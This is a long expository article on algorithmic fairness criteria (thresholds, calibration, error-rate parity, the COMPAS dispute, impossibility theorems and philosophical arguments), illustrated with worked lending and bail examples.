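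Suppose detaining someone does 0.45 units of harm in group A and 0.35 in group B. The best cut-off for A is then 45%, so its 400 members at 40% risk should be released. Detaining each of them would do 0.45 units of harm and prevent only 0.40, so releasing all 400 reduces total harm by 20 units. If detention in A does only 0.35 units of harm, releasing them increases total harm by 20 units.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues add that group A would bear most of such a loss, because most violent crime is committed by someone the victim knows. They conclude that where harms and benefits stay within communities and are about equal for everyone, the best threshold overall is also best for each community. This is a good reply to someone who wants a higher threshold for A simply because more of its members are in jail. It does not answer Huq, who denies that the harms are equal. In the example, the disagreement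 is about whether the harm of detaining a member of A is more or less than 0.40 of the benefit of preventing a crime, and such harms are hard to estimate.

The defenders would let judges use discretion to account for individual circumstances, such as the children, as long as this does not introduce bias. They also suggest remedies that keep a common threshold, such as raising the cut-off for everyone. If a court detained only people at 70% risk, the number of harmless detainees in the running example would drop from 570 to 150, and the value from 210 to 175. The disparity would grow in relative terms, though, with 22% of harmless people detained in A and 4% in B. Better still, the court could replace jail with supervision in the community, so that a mistake does less damage.

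Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that maximizing public safety with a fixed number of detentions is equivalent to choosing a different cost c, so a limit on capacity is less of a problem than it looks. With 500 places, the best rule detains the 500 people at 70% risk in the two groups, as would any cut-off above 40% and up to 70%. With 800 places, it can also detain 300 of the 700 people at 40% risk, and the total is the same whichever 300 are chosen. Taking them all from A would be as efficient as a lottery. Efficiency therefore cannot be the only reason for treating these people alike, and a lender with more good applicants than capital might deliberately favour one group among those tied at the cut-off.

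Spillovers weaken the argument more, because the value of a decision about one person may depend on the decisions about others. A university that wants students to learn from classmates unlike themselves may not get the best class by admitting the applicants with the highest individual scores. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept different standards for different groups in such cases. They also accept that a decision maker who dislikes uncertainty might depart from a common threshold if the estimates are less certain for one group. They regard the single threshold as a natural starting point, which is a weaker claim than that fairness requires it.

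### What a loan does to the next application

The 2017 theorem is about immediate utility, so it doesn't account for how a decision changes people afterwards. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) built a one-step model of how lending decisions change credit scores. Repayment raises a borrower's score by a fixed amount, default lowers it by a fixed amount, and a refused applicant's score stays the same on average. As a bank lends to more of a group, starting with its safest members, the gain in the group's average score rises at first, then falls, and can become a loss.

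"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" compares three banks. The first maximizes profit using a single threshold. The other two also seek profit, but the second must lend to equal shares of both groups, and the third must lend to equal shares of the people in each group who would repay. The first bank never lowers a group's average score, provided that, as risk rises, loans stop being profitable for the bank before they stop benefiting borrowers on average. This condition is plausible because a bank can lose the amount it lent but can gain only the interest. The other two banks may raise the disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the risk distributions and the sizes of the groups. Excessive lending harms the disadvantaged group when that group is small enough, because the bank then gives up less profit by making bad loans to it than by refusing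 good ones in the larger group. The third bank may also lend less to the disadvantaged group than the first bank would.

In the running example, suppose that repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default removes 150. A loan then adds 52.5 points on average for someone at 10% risk and removes 15 for someone at 40% risk. Under the single-threshold rule, 200 members of A receive loans, and the group's average score rises by 10.5 points. Under the equal-share rule, the 400 members at 40% risk also receive loans, and the average rises by 4.5 points. Still, 240 of those 400 people would repay and gain from the loan.

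These results support the single threshold, but less strongly if the bank misjudges one group. When a bank systematically underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it lends that group too little even by its own standard, and a constraint that pushes it to lend more does good in a wider range of cases.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, identify conditions under which a single-threshold lender makes less profit than it could. They judge each policy by its results in the population it creates. A loan to someone just short of the lender's break-even point costs the lender almost nothing now. If she repays, she returns as a profitable customer, and if she defaults, the lender can turn her away next time. Lending slightly more to the disadvantaged group therefore raises later profit. If the fairness goal is to lower the refusal rate of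 the worst-off group, then under these conditions some fairer policy is at least as good for both the lender and that group, and better for at least one of them.

The test used 500,000 simulated applicants drawn from American credit-score data and a lender who earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default. The lender's own best cut-off for Black applicants was a credit score of about 655. When repayment added 75 points and default removed 150, policies with a cut-off between about 580 and about 655 did worse than a fairer policy. The cut-off for white applicants hardly changed. But equalizing the two groups' refusal rates required a higher cut-off for white applicants, and since they were 88% of the sample, the lender's later results were best when it ignored fairness altogether.

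The comparison counts only the lender's results after the scores have changed, so it omits losses on the additional loans in the first round. Those losses are tiny near the break-even point but may not be for applicants 75 points below it. The result also depends on how success is measured. In a simulation where scores could only fall, a lender judged by accuracy appeared to gain from lending to more Black applicants, because those who defaulted became easier to refuse correctly.

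The two papers are compatible. In the 2026 simulation, the lender refuses anyone with more than about a 17% risk of default, but borrowers gain on average up to a risk of 33%, so extra loans to people between those figures would help them on average. In the running example, the bank already lends up to a risk of 35%, so further lending would not help the remaining applicants on average. How much more cautious real lenders are than their applicants' interests require has to be measured, and will differ between markets.

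Corbett-Davies and colleagues concede that lending preferentially to minorities might lead to a more productive distribution of wealth in the long run, but argue that a threshold is still the best rule once someone has settled how to weigh private profit against public benefit. Liu and colleagues' own alternative partly supports them. It maximizes the disadvantaged group's average improvement subject to a limit on lost profit, and the solution is a threshold within that group. However, this threshold may differ from the one for everyone else, which is the point in dispute.

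### Why the hit rates differ, and how to equalize them

The single-threshold rule's hit rates are 55% in group A and 47.5% in group B, even though its scores are exact. A calibrated score distinguishes people at 40% risk from people at 70% risk, but the rule flags both, and a larger share of the people flagged in A are at 70%.

Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, contrast calibration, which doesn't carry over from scores to decisions, with fairness criteria that do. If a score has the same distribution in both groups, any cut-off flags the same share of each. If it has the same distribution among the harmless people in both groups, any cut-off produces equal false positive rates.

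A decision maker who wants predictive parity, meaning equal hit rates, must give up the common threshold. In the running example, the best such rule flags the same 800 people in A, but in B only the 100 people at 70% risk and 100 of the 300 at 40%. These are the people in the "high" category under the previous section's coarse categories. Both hit rates are 55%, and the value is 200.

In 2022 Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, showed that in general the best rule for a group depends on whether the common hit rate is above or below the group's base rate. They treat selection as the favourable decision, such as granting a loan, so the hit rate is the share of borrowers who repay. For a given hit rate, every selected person is worth the same on average, so the bank wants to select as many people as possible. It starts with the applicants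 most likely to repay and works down if the hit rate must be above the group's base rate, but if the hit rate must be below it, the bank starts with those least likely to repay and works up, leaving out the most likely.

Their invented loan example shows that this can happen at the optimum. A bank gains 7 from a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so without a constraint it lends to anyone with at least a 30% chance of repaying. In the large group 39% would repay, and in a group a tenth as large 60% would. If hit rates must be equal, the bank does best by lending to members of the large group with at least a 37% chance of repaying and to members of the small group with at most an 84% chance. It turns away the small group's safest borrowers because lending to them would raise the group's hit rate too much. When the groups are the same size, the bank no longer turns away the safest borrowers,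 but members of the disadvantaged group need at least a 44% chance of repaying to get a loan, while members of the other group need only 8%.

Equal hit rates also leave a gap among the people not flagged. In the running example's version, 10% of them in A had the bad outcome and 17.5% in B. Benger and Ligett use "predictive parity" for the stricter requirement that both figures match across groups. Baumann and colleagues had solved this problem for scores spread continuously from 0 to 1, but many real tools have only a few possible scores. Benger and Ligett's algorithm handles those, and needs only calibrated scores and each person's group:

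1. For each group and each share flagged, find the highest possible hit rate by flagging the top scores first, with a lottery at the last score if necessary.
2. Work out which combinations of hit rate and bad-outcome rate among the unflagged each group can reach. Mixing the rule from step 1 with random selection reaches the less accurate combinations.
3. Keep the combinations that both groups can reach, and choose the most valuable.

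In the running example, the best combination is a hit rate of 56.5% and a bad-outcome rate of 18% among the people not flagged. The table compares the rules, with the lotteries rounded to whole people.

| Rule | Flagged in A | Flagged in B | Flagged at 40% risk in A | Flagged at 40% risk in B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-threshold rule | 800 | 400 | 400 of 400 | 300 of 300 | 210 |
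| Equal hit rates | 800 | 200 | 400 of 400 | 100 of 300 | 200 |
| Equal hit rates and equal rates among the unflagged | 727 | 182 | 327 of 400 | 82 of 300 | 195 |
| Equal shares flagged | 400 | 400 | none | 300 of 300 | 190 |
| Pooled-score rule | 1,000 | 400 | 400 of 400 | 300 of 300 | 160 |

Baumann and colleagues prove that matching both figures normally forces the decision maker, in every group but one, to pass over some people in favour of less suitable members of the same group. This does not happen in the running example, because both groups can reach the best combination by flagging their riskiest members first. Even so, a person at 40% risk has an 82% chance of detention in A and 27% in B.

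The two kinds of parity require moving the thresholds in opposite directions. Equal shares require leniency towards A, the group with more high-risk members, while equal hit rates require it towards B, which already had half as many people flagged. Someone who objects to the single-threshold rule because it detains too many members of A would therefore make the imbalance worse by demanding predictive parity.

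## Equal error rates and their conflict with calibration

The single-threshold rule flags 67% of the harmless people in group A and 28% of those in group B. Error-rate parity rules out gaps like this by requiring false positive rates, false negative rates or both to be equal across groups. Much of the current debate about it began with an argument over COMPAS.

### The COMPAS dispute of 2016

In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS that began with two people booked into jail in Florida, Borden and Prater. COMPAS rated Borden, who is black, high risk and Prater, who is white, low risk. Two years later Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving eight years in prison for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics.

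Two cases are very little evidence about a score, but the reporters also had records of thousands of people scored in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They treated a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of reoffending and checked whether police arrested the person again within two years. The first three rows below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016). The base rates come from Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), which uses the same data on 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants.

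| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Hit rate | 63% | 59% |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica relied on the first two rows. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled black defendants risky nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it labelled white defendants low risk far more often than black defendants. The reporters concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

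Northpointe, which developed COMPAS and is now called equivant, relied on the third row. About six in ten people labelled risky reoffended, whether black or white. According to equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company also complained that ProPublica's statistics ignored the different base rates. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended COMPAS on the ground that it was calibrated. Corbett-Davies and colleagues later also found that COMPAS was calibrated. Among defendants who scored seven, 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants reoffended.

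In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) identified a mistake in ProPublica's data. The reporters had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up, but only if they had not reoffended. This inflated the overall reoffending rate to 45.1%, when it should have been 36.2%. The mistake hardly affects the false positive rate, which concerns only people who did not reoffend, or the false negative rate, which concerns only people who did. It does affect the hit rate, which depends on both groups. If both error rates stay the same, correcting the base rate lowers an overall hit rate of 61% to about 52%. The mistake therefore made COMPAS look better on its developer's preferred measure, but correcting it does not overturn ProPublica's main finding.

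### An identity linking the four rates

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' findings were connected by arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The bad outcome is real for pN of them, and the decision maker flags (1 − FNR)pN of these, where FNR is the false negative rate. If the hit rate is h, there are (1 − h)/h false positives for every correct flag. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N harmless people gives the false positive rate:

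FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − h) / h] × (1 − FNR)

Under the single-threshold rule, the identity gives these figures:

- Group A: (0.46/0.54) × (0.45/0.55) × 0.957 = 0.667
- Group B: (0.25/0.75) × (0.525/0.475) × 0.76 = 0.28

Putting the last three rows of the COMPAS table into the identity gives false positive rates of 44% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. These match ProPublica's rates, found earlier by counting, to within rounding.

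If two groups have the same hit rate and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are equal, so the false positive rates can be equal only if the base rates are. The only exceptions are trivial rules that never flag a harmless person or never catch anyone. In Broward County the first factor was 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. Even with identical hit rates and false negative rates, the false positive rate would have been 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

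Equalizing hit rates, as Northpointe's standard requires, can widen the gap in false positive rates and so move a rule further from ProPublica's standard. The rule with equal hit rates in the previous section flags only 200 people in group B, 90 of them harmless, so group B's false positive rate drops to 12% while group A's stays at 66.7%.

Some critics said that ProPublica's cut-off was too low and that only scores above 7 should count as high risk. Chouldechova found large gaps in the error rates at that cut-off too. She also cited estimates that missing a reoffender costs between 2.6 and 15 or more times as much as a false alarm. If correct decisions have no extra value, the formula for the best cut-off gives thresholds of 28% and 6% for those ratios. Thresholds that low give little support to a stricter definition of high risk.

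### The same conflict in the scores

Hit rates depend on a cut-off, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2017) that error-rate parity can conflict with calibration even without one. Their version of parity requires the average score of harmless people to be the same in both groups, and likewise the average score of people with the bad outcome.

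Call these averages x and y. If the score matches the frequency of the bad outcome in a group, the average score in the group must equal its base rate p:

p·y + (1 − p)·x = p

A second group with base rate q and the same two averages must satisfy q·y + (1 − q)·x = q. Subtracting this from the first group's equation gives (p − q)(y − x) = p − q. If the base rates differ, then y − x = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so y must be 1 and x must be 0. Both requirements can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect, with everyone who will have the bad outcome scoring 1 and everyone else scoring 0.

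In the running example, the exact scores give x = 0.37 and y = 0.57 in group A, and x = 0.20 and y = 0.41 in group B. Both groups satisfy the equation up to rounding, since 0.46 × 0.57 + 0.54 × 0.37 ≈ 0.46 and 0.25 × 0.41 + 0.75 × 0.20 ≈ 0.25. No score in the example is wrong, but harmless members of A still score 0.17 higher on average than harmless members of B.

Making the averages approximately equal is almost as hard. If the two groups' averages may differ by up to ε, the same subtraction shows that y − x must be at least 1 − ε/|p − q| in each group. With base rates of 46% and 25% and a tolerance of five points, the averages for the two kinds of people would have to differ by at least 76 points within each group. In the example they differ by about 20.

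*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a new proof of this result and also proves a broader one. Whenever the data on two groups differ, even if the base rates are equal, a model that passes any finite checklist of fairness criteria fails some further criterion. The theorem is a good reason not to treat passing a checklist as proof that a model is fair. It is less persuasive as a claim about injustice, because it counts any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, and some differences may not matter to anyone.

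Chouldechova's theorem shows that decisions cannot have both equal hit rates and equal error rates. For scores, Kleinberg and colleagues rule out calibration together with equal average scores. Neither of these older theorems rules out a calibrated score that leads to decisions with equal error rates, if hit rates may differ.

### The equal-false-positive rule

The most direct way to satisfy ProPublica's complaint is to equalize only the false positive rates. In the running example, the decision maker can keep group B's rule, which flags 28% of B's harmless people, and flag fewer people in A. A 28% rate allows 151 false positives among A's 540 harmless people. Flagging everyone in A at 70% risk produces 120 of these, and the other 31 must come from the 240 harmless people at 40% risk, which is 13% of them. The equal-false-positive rule therefore flags everyone in A at 70% risk and a randomly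 chosen 13% of those at 40%.

That is 52 people out of 400. The other 348 go free or get the loan, while all 300 members of B at the same risk are detained or refused. The lottery also treats members of A differently from one another only because the quota has run out.

The value, again measured in prevented harms, falls from 210 to 193, entirely because 348 people are no longer flagged. Flagging them would have prevented 139 harms, while the burden of flagging them is equivalent to 122 prevented harms. No other rule with equal false positive rates does better, because a higher common rate would mean flagging people at 10% risk in B, and a lower one would mean releasing more people at 40% risk in both groups.

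The rule also reverses the disparity in false negative rates, raising A's from 4.3% to 34.6%, above B's 24%. The hit rates move further apart, to 66.5% in A and 47.5% in B.

### What parity would have cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated these losses in 2017 with ProPublica's data. They kept 3,377 black and white defendants whom they could classify as arrested or not arrested for a violent crime within two years. They fitted their own model to everything in the data except race, rather than relying on the COMPAS scores. Every rule they considered detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS had scored 5 or higher.

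With a single threshold, the court would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those not later arrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The researchers found the safest rule that satisfied each of three fairness requirements, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

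| Requirement | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares detained | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal shares detained among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

A court using any of these rules detains 300 of every 1,000 defendants. If it equalizes false positive rates, 42 of those 300 are people it would have released under a single threshold, and it releases 42 riskier people instead.

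These increases in crime are real, but they depend on how the comparison is set up. The percentages are relative to the crime committed by released defendants under the safest rule, so they may amount to few crimes. The comparison also holds the number of detainees fixed, and arrests for violent crime are an imperfect measure of violent crime. Someone who values error-rate parity could decide that it justifies a 7% increase.

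In their 2018 review, Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued that equalizing false positive rates may leave both groups worse off. They assumed that the best threshold for detention was 25%. The least harmful way to equalize the rates was then to lower the threshold to 17% for white defendants and raise it to 31% for black defendants. This would jail more white defendants than the balance of harms justified. If most victims belong to the same community as the offender, black communities would bear most of the harm done by the high-risk black defendants released.

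That argument depends on 25% being the right threshold for everyone, and a small change in the harm done by detention can change the answer. In the running example, the loss of 17 disappears if detention does 0.40 units of harm instead of 0.35.

### Why anyone wants equal error rates

The basic argument for equal error rates is that like cases should be treated alike. If detention is meant to prevent violent crime, two people who would not commit one are alike in the relevant respect and should have the same chance of staying out of jail. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* defends balanced scores in this way, as a form of what economists call horizontal equity.

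Chouldechova connects error rates to the burden people bear. Suppose a court jails everyone labelled high risk for 60 days and nobody else. The expected difference in jail time between harmless members of two groups is 60 days multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. In the running example, a harmless member of A spends 40 days in jail on average, and a harmless member of B about 17. Her formula does not depend on how the gap in error rates arose, so the difference is 23 days whether or not someone rigged the score.

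Incentives provide another argument for equal error rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) models people who decide whether to comply with a rule, knowing that an institution will later judge them on imperfect evidence. The reward for complying depends on how much it lowers their chance of being flagged, which is the share of guilty people flagged minus the share of innocent people flagged. If the running example described tax audits, honesty would lower the chance of an audit by 29 percentage points in A (from 96% to 67%) and by 48 in B (from 76% to 28%). Members of A would have less reason to be honest because the rule would flag so many of them anyway. Penn and Patty cite a 2020 result by Jung and colleagues that where the evidence is equally informative about both groups, the rule that minimizes crime has equal error rates.

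The logic is sound where behaviour responds to the rule, but much of the evidence at a bail hearing is a criminal record, which the defendant can no longer change.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) suggested that requiring equal error rates gives developers a reason to collect better data on the group with more errors. This would work if a high false positive rate were a sign of poor information, but it often has other causes.

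The AUC is the chance that a score ranks someone with the bad outcome above someone without it, counting ties as half. In the running example, it is 0.74 for group A and 0.76 for group B. The score is about equally informative for both groups, yet one group's false positive rate is more than twice the other's. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found the same pattern in Broward County, where the AUC was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants.

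They then deliberately made the scores for black defendants worse by merging larger and larger sets of low-risk and high-risk people and giving everyone in a set its average score, as in the pooled-score rule. With the cut-off at 25%, the false positive rate for black defendants fell as the scores got worse. It matched the rate for white defendants when the AUC had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance. By then, the black defendants still detained had been selected largely by chance rather than because they were the riskiest.

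Blurring has this effect only when the group's average risk is below the cut-off, as it is here (21% against 25%) but not in group A. Either way, a developer who has to equalize false positive rates may find it easier to discard information than to collect it.

A falling false positive rate need not mean that a group is better off, either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine prosecutors who begin to charge many black people with minor drug offences. These new defendants pose little risk of violence, so the court releases them. If 200 such people at 10% risk joined group A, its harmless members would increase from 540 to 720 while the false positives stayed at 360. The false positive rate would fall from 67% to 50% only because 200 more people had been arrested.

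These replies show that the false positive rate is a bad way to detect bias or poor data. They don't answer the complaint about the extra 23 days in jail, which concerns who bears the harm caused by uncertainty, not whether the score is accurate.

### Equalizing errors by lottery

Hardt and colleagues also showed how to equalize both error rates without rebuilding the score. The developer applies a separate rule to the existing score for each group, with a lottery where necessary. Within each group, the score limits how many bad outcomes the decision maker can catch at a given false positive rate. The developer picks the most valuable combination of error rates that falls within both groups' limits.

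In the running example, that means flagging the 400 members of A at 70% risk and nobody else in that group. This gives a false positive rate of 22.2% and a false negative rate of 39.1%. The evidence for group B allows a lower false negative rate at the same false positive rate, so the decision maker has to deliberately do worse there to match group A. One way is to flag 82 of the 100 people at 70% risk and 237 of the 300 at 40%.

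| Rule | False positive rate, A / B | False negative rate, A / B | Hit rate, A / B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-threshold rule | 66.7% / 28% | 4.3% / 24% | 55% / 47.5% | 210 |
| Equal hit rates | 66.7% / 12% | 4.3% / 56% | 55% / 55% | 200 |
| Equal-false-positive rule | 28% / 28% | 34.6% / 24% | 66.5% / 47.5% | 193 |
| Both error rates equal | 22.2% / 22.2% | 39.1% / 39.1% | 70% / 47.7% | 181 |

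Besides losing 29 units of value, the court releases 18 people in B at 70% risk while detaining 237 safer members of the same group. It would be hard to explain to any of the 237 why this is fair.

In *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), Pleiss and colleagues examined which error measures can be equal across groups if the scores stay calibrated. At most one can, such as the average score of harmless people. Their method equalizes that measure by giving randomly chosen members of the better-scored group their group's base rate instead of individual scores. As a result, some people lose the benefit of their own records.

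Even this can fail. In the running example, withholding information can raise the average score of people without the bad outcome from 37% to at most 46% in A, and from 20% to at most 25% in B. These ranges do not overlap, so the two averages cannot be made equal. The same is true for people with the bad outcome, whose average score can fall from 57% to no lower than 46% in A, and from 41% to no lower than 25% in B.

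### Calibrated scores that lead to equal errors

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, study a combination that neither impossibility theorem rules out. The score is calibrated, the decisions have equal error rates, and both groups face the same cut-off. This is possible whenever some rule with equal error rates meets two conditions in each group. The hit rate, which is the share of bad outcomes among people flagged, must be at least as high as the cut-off, and the share among people not flagged must be below it. Better evidence makes these conditions easier to meet, and a very high or very low cut-off makes them harder to meet.

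The last rule in the table passes with a cut-off of 35%. Its hit rates, 70% in A and 47.7% in B, are above the cut-off, while the bad outcome occurs among 30% of the people not flagged in A and 14% of those not flagged in B, which are both below it. The developer can therefore give the 400 flagged members of A a score of 70% and the other 600 a score of 30%, and use 47.7% and 14% in B, so that every score matches the frequency of the bad outcome. A judge who sees only these scores and detains everyone at 35% or above will produce equal error rates while using the same threshold for both groups.

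But the 400 members of A at 40% risk now score 30%, because the developer has averaged them with the 200 people at 10%. The pooled-score rule uses the same kind of averaging, though here it serves a better purpose. Reich and Vijaykumar's algorithm searches for the most accurate score that equalizes error rates, so it would blur the risks less than this two-value version, but it still has to keep the judge from seeing that those 400 people are above the cut-off. It also randomizes some scores and leaves the hit rates unequal. And because the developer builds the score around one cut-off, a judge who chooses another may get unequal error rates again. An extension covers a range of cut-offs but reduces accuracy further.

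In practice, a score can have equal error rates and stay calibrated with only a modest loss of accuracy. Reich and Vijaykumar removed the error gaps in the Broward County scores while keeping them calibrated. In a second test, they used an American household survey with more than 1,800 variables to predict who would be able to pay rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. A hypothetical lender approved only people with about a 90% or better chance of being able to pay. Under the most accurate score, 79.5% of creditworthy people with more education got loans, compared with 66.1% of those with less. Under their method, 72.7% of each group got loans, and the lender's loss rose by 3%.

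Leaving the sensitive variables out of the model lowered the approval rates for creditworthy people in the two groups to 60.3% and 51.8%, both lower than under the method that used all the variables. The lender's loss was 14% higher than with the most accurate score. This test equalized only one error rate, however, so among people who would not pay, the lender still approved 29.9% of the more educated and 33.9% of the less educated.

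### A fixed total of unfairness

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* replaces the question of whether both criteria can hold with the question of how badly they must fail. For any score that matches outcome frequencies in the population as a whole,

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × [Pr(A | Y = 1) − Pr(A | Y = 0)]

Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the difference between their outcome frequencies at the same score. Both are weighted averages of the kind described earlier. The factor in brackets is group A's share of the people with the bad outcome minus its share of the people without it. In the running example, it equals 460/710 − 540/1,290 = 0.229 for any score.

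| Score | Mean squared error | Imbalance | Miscalibration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 0.173 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 |
| 46% for all of A, exact scores in B | 0.198 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 35.5% for everyone | 0.229 | 0 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

Giving everyone the same score removes all the imbalance but creates a larger amount of miscalibration. This follows from the identity, because a less accurate score has a larger total of miscalibration and imbalance. In experiments with the COMPAS data, methods that improved one measure likewise tended to worsen another, and those that reduced accuracy increased the total.

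This is a useful argument for better prediction, but it does not resolve the conflict between equal error rates and calibration. The total is a net figure. A disadvantage to A among harmless people can cancel a disadvantage to B among the others, so the total can be small even when both gaps are large. The identity also gives no reason to prefer one kind of unfairness to the other.

The conflict can disappear when the outcome is a quantity instead of a yes or no. Suppose borrowers repay anything from none to all of a loan, and the lender's evidence reveals only whether someone will repay more than half. The lender predicts 75% repayment for those who will and 25% for everyone else. If a larger share of one group repays more than half, but the groups do not differ within the upper or lower half, the predictions are calibrated and balanced even though the groups' average repayments differ.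 The case is contrived, because real evidence rarely sorts people so cleanly, but it shows that part of the conflict comes from reducing outcomes to two values.

### When behaviour responds to the rule

Both impossibility theorems take the base rates as given, but Penn and Patty let them change. In their model, complying with a rule has a private cost that varies from person to person, and people comply if that cost is less than the reward for a favourable decision multiplied by how much complying raises their probability of getting one. An institution can first equalize the error rates by lottery, as Hardt and colleagues do, and then adjust the reward or penalty in each group until the same share of each group complies. The base rates and error rates are then equal across groups, so the hit rates are too.

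In one of their examples, half of the first group and 16% of the second would comply without any incentive. The institution attaches no consequences to its decisions about the first group, but attaches consequences to its decisions about the second that are large enough to make half of that group comply too. All the statistics now match, but the same decision places a heavy burden on a member of the second group and none on a member of the first.

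Penn and Patty show that this inequality is sometimes avoidable. If the costs of complying vary more within one group than within the other, there may be a single reward at which both groups comply equally often. In a second example, both groups comply 84% of the time at that reward, well above what either would do without an incentive. In a third, their compliance rates match only at 16%, which the institution can reach only by punishing people for complying. If complying is harder across the board for one group, no single reward makes the rates equal.

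The approach works only if people know the rule in advance and can still change their behavior, as taxpayers and firms subject to inspection can.

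## Arguments over which criterion fairness requires

Error-rate parity and calibration usually cannot both hold, and the mathematics does not determine which one to give up. If fairness required both, almost every imperfect prediction about groups with different base rates would be unfair in some way. Several philosophers think this conclusion is premature, because some of the criteria may not be requirements of fairness.

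### Coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, invents a case in which nobody could suspect bias. Each person receives a coin at random, with a label giving its exact chance of landing heads, and then goes to one of two rooms, also at random. The task is to predict whose coins will land heads. The obvious method uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. Hedden's argument runs as follows:

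1. This method is perfectly fair, and in particular it is not unfair to anyone because of their room.
2. The method can violate every standard statistical criterion except calibration within groups, meaning that the score matches the frequency in each group.
3. If a perfectly fair method can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.
4. So fairness requires none of these criteria, except perhaps calibration within groups.

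For the second premise, suppose twelve people in room 1 have coins with a 75% chance of heads and eight have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room 2, ten people have coins with a 60% chance of heads and ten have coins with a 40% chance. If the results match the chances, ten coins land heads in each room, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
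| Hit rate | 75% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Average score, coins that land heads | 69% | 52% |
| Average score, coins that land tails | 31% | 48% |

This example violates ten of the eleven criteria Hedden lists. The rates differ because most people in room 1 are clear cases, while everyone in room 2 is a close call.

One objection to the first premise is that a prediction nobody acts on cannot be unfair, so the method is only trivially fair. Hedden replies that this concedes the premise. He adds that a belief may wrong someone even if nobody acts on it, as when a guest at a club assumes that a Black man there is on the staff. His best reply is that even if the predictions carried prizes and penalties, the method would still not treat anyone differently because of their room.

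Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022) raise a more serious objection in *People are not coins*. They distinguish predictions based on data about one person from predictions that use data about similar people. A coin's label describes that particular coin, whereas a credit score mostly reflects how other borrowers with similar records behaved. A criterion that is unnecessary for the first kind of prediction might still be necessary for the second, which is the usual kind in lending and bail.

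Hedden gives a second version of the case, which partly meets this objection. In it, real people are scored by any perfectly calibrated method of predicting reoffending or default, then sent to two rooms at random. The error rates may well differ between the rooms, even though nobody's score depends on their room. So unequal error rates are not unfair merely because the scores use data about other people. But this version still assumes that each score equals the individual's own probability, which data about similar people can't guarantee.

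Rooms also differ from races because race affects what records people have. Hedden accepts this and replies that a single counterexample is enough. His reply succeeds against anyone who thinks error rates must be equal across any two groups, but not against a critic who requires equality only across race, sex and other socially important groupings. Such a critic should still explain why social importance makes an otherwise harmless statistical difference unfair.

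The third premise is compatible with a weaker view, that violating a criterion counts against a method's fairness but is not enough to make the method unfair. Hedden replies that in a perfectly fair case a violation does not count against the method at all. He does allow that a violation can be evidence of some other unfairness.

### Long's argument from preference

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that fairness does not require equal false positive rates by asking who could complain about unequal ones. In the example, a teacher marks papers from two classes, and each paper deserves an A or a B. In both classes, 20% of the Bs she gives are undeserved. In the first class, 20 papers deserve an A, and she gives ten Bs, two of them undeserved. In the second, ten papers deserve an A, and she gives 20 Bs, four of them undeserved. The false positive rate, meaning the share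 of students deserving an A who got a B, is therefore 10% in the first class and 40% in the second.

One of the four in the second class complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in the first. Long replies that he has no reason to wish he had been there, because the teacher would have marked his paper in the same way. The general argument has three steps:

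1. A higher false positive rate in someone's own group gives them no reason to prefer belonging to the other group.
2. If an inequality gives nobody such a reason, nobody can complain of procedural unfairness because of it.
3. If nobody can complain, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair.

In the running example, the single-threshold rule flags a harmless person at 40% risk whether they belong to A or B. Under the equal-false-positive rule, the same person has a 13% chance of being detained in A but is certain to be detained in B, so the 300 members of B at that risk have a reason to wish they belonged to A.

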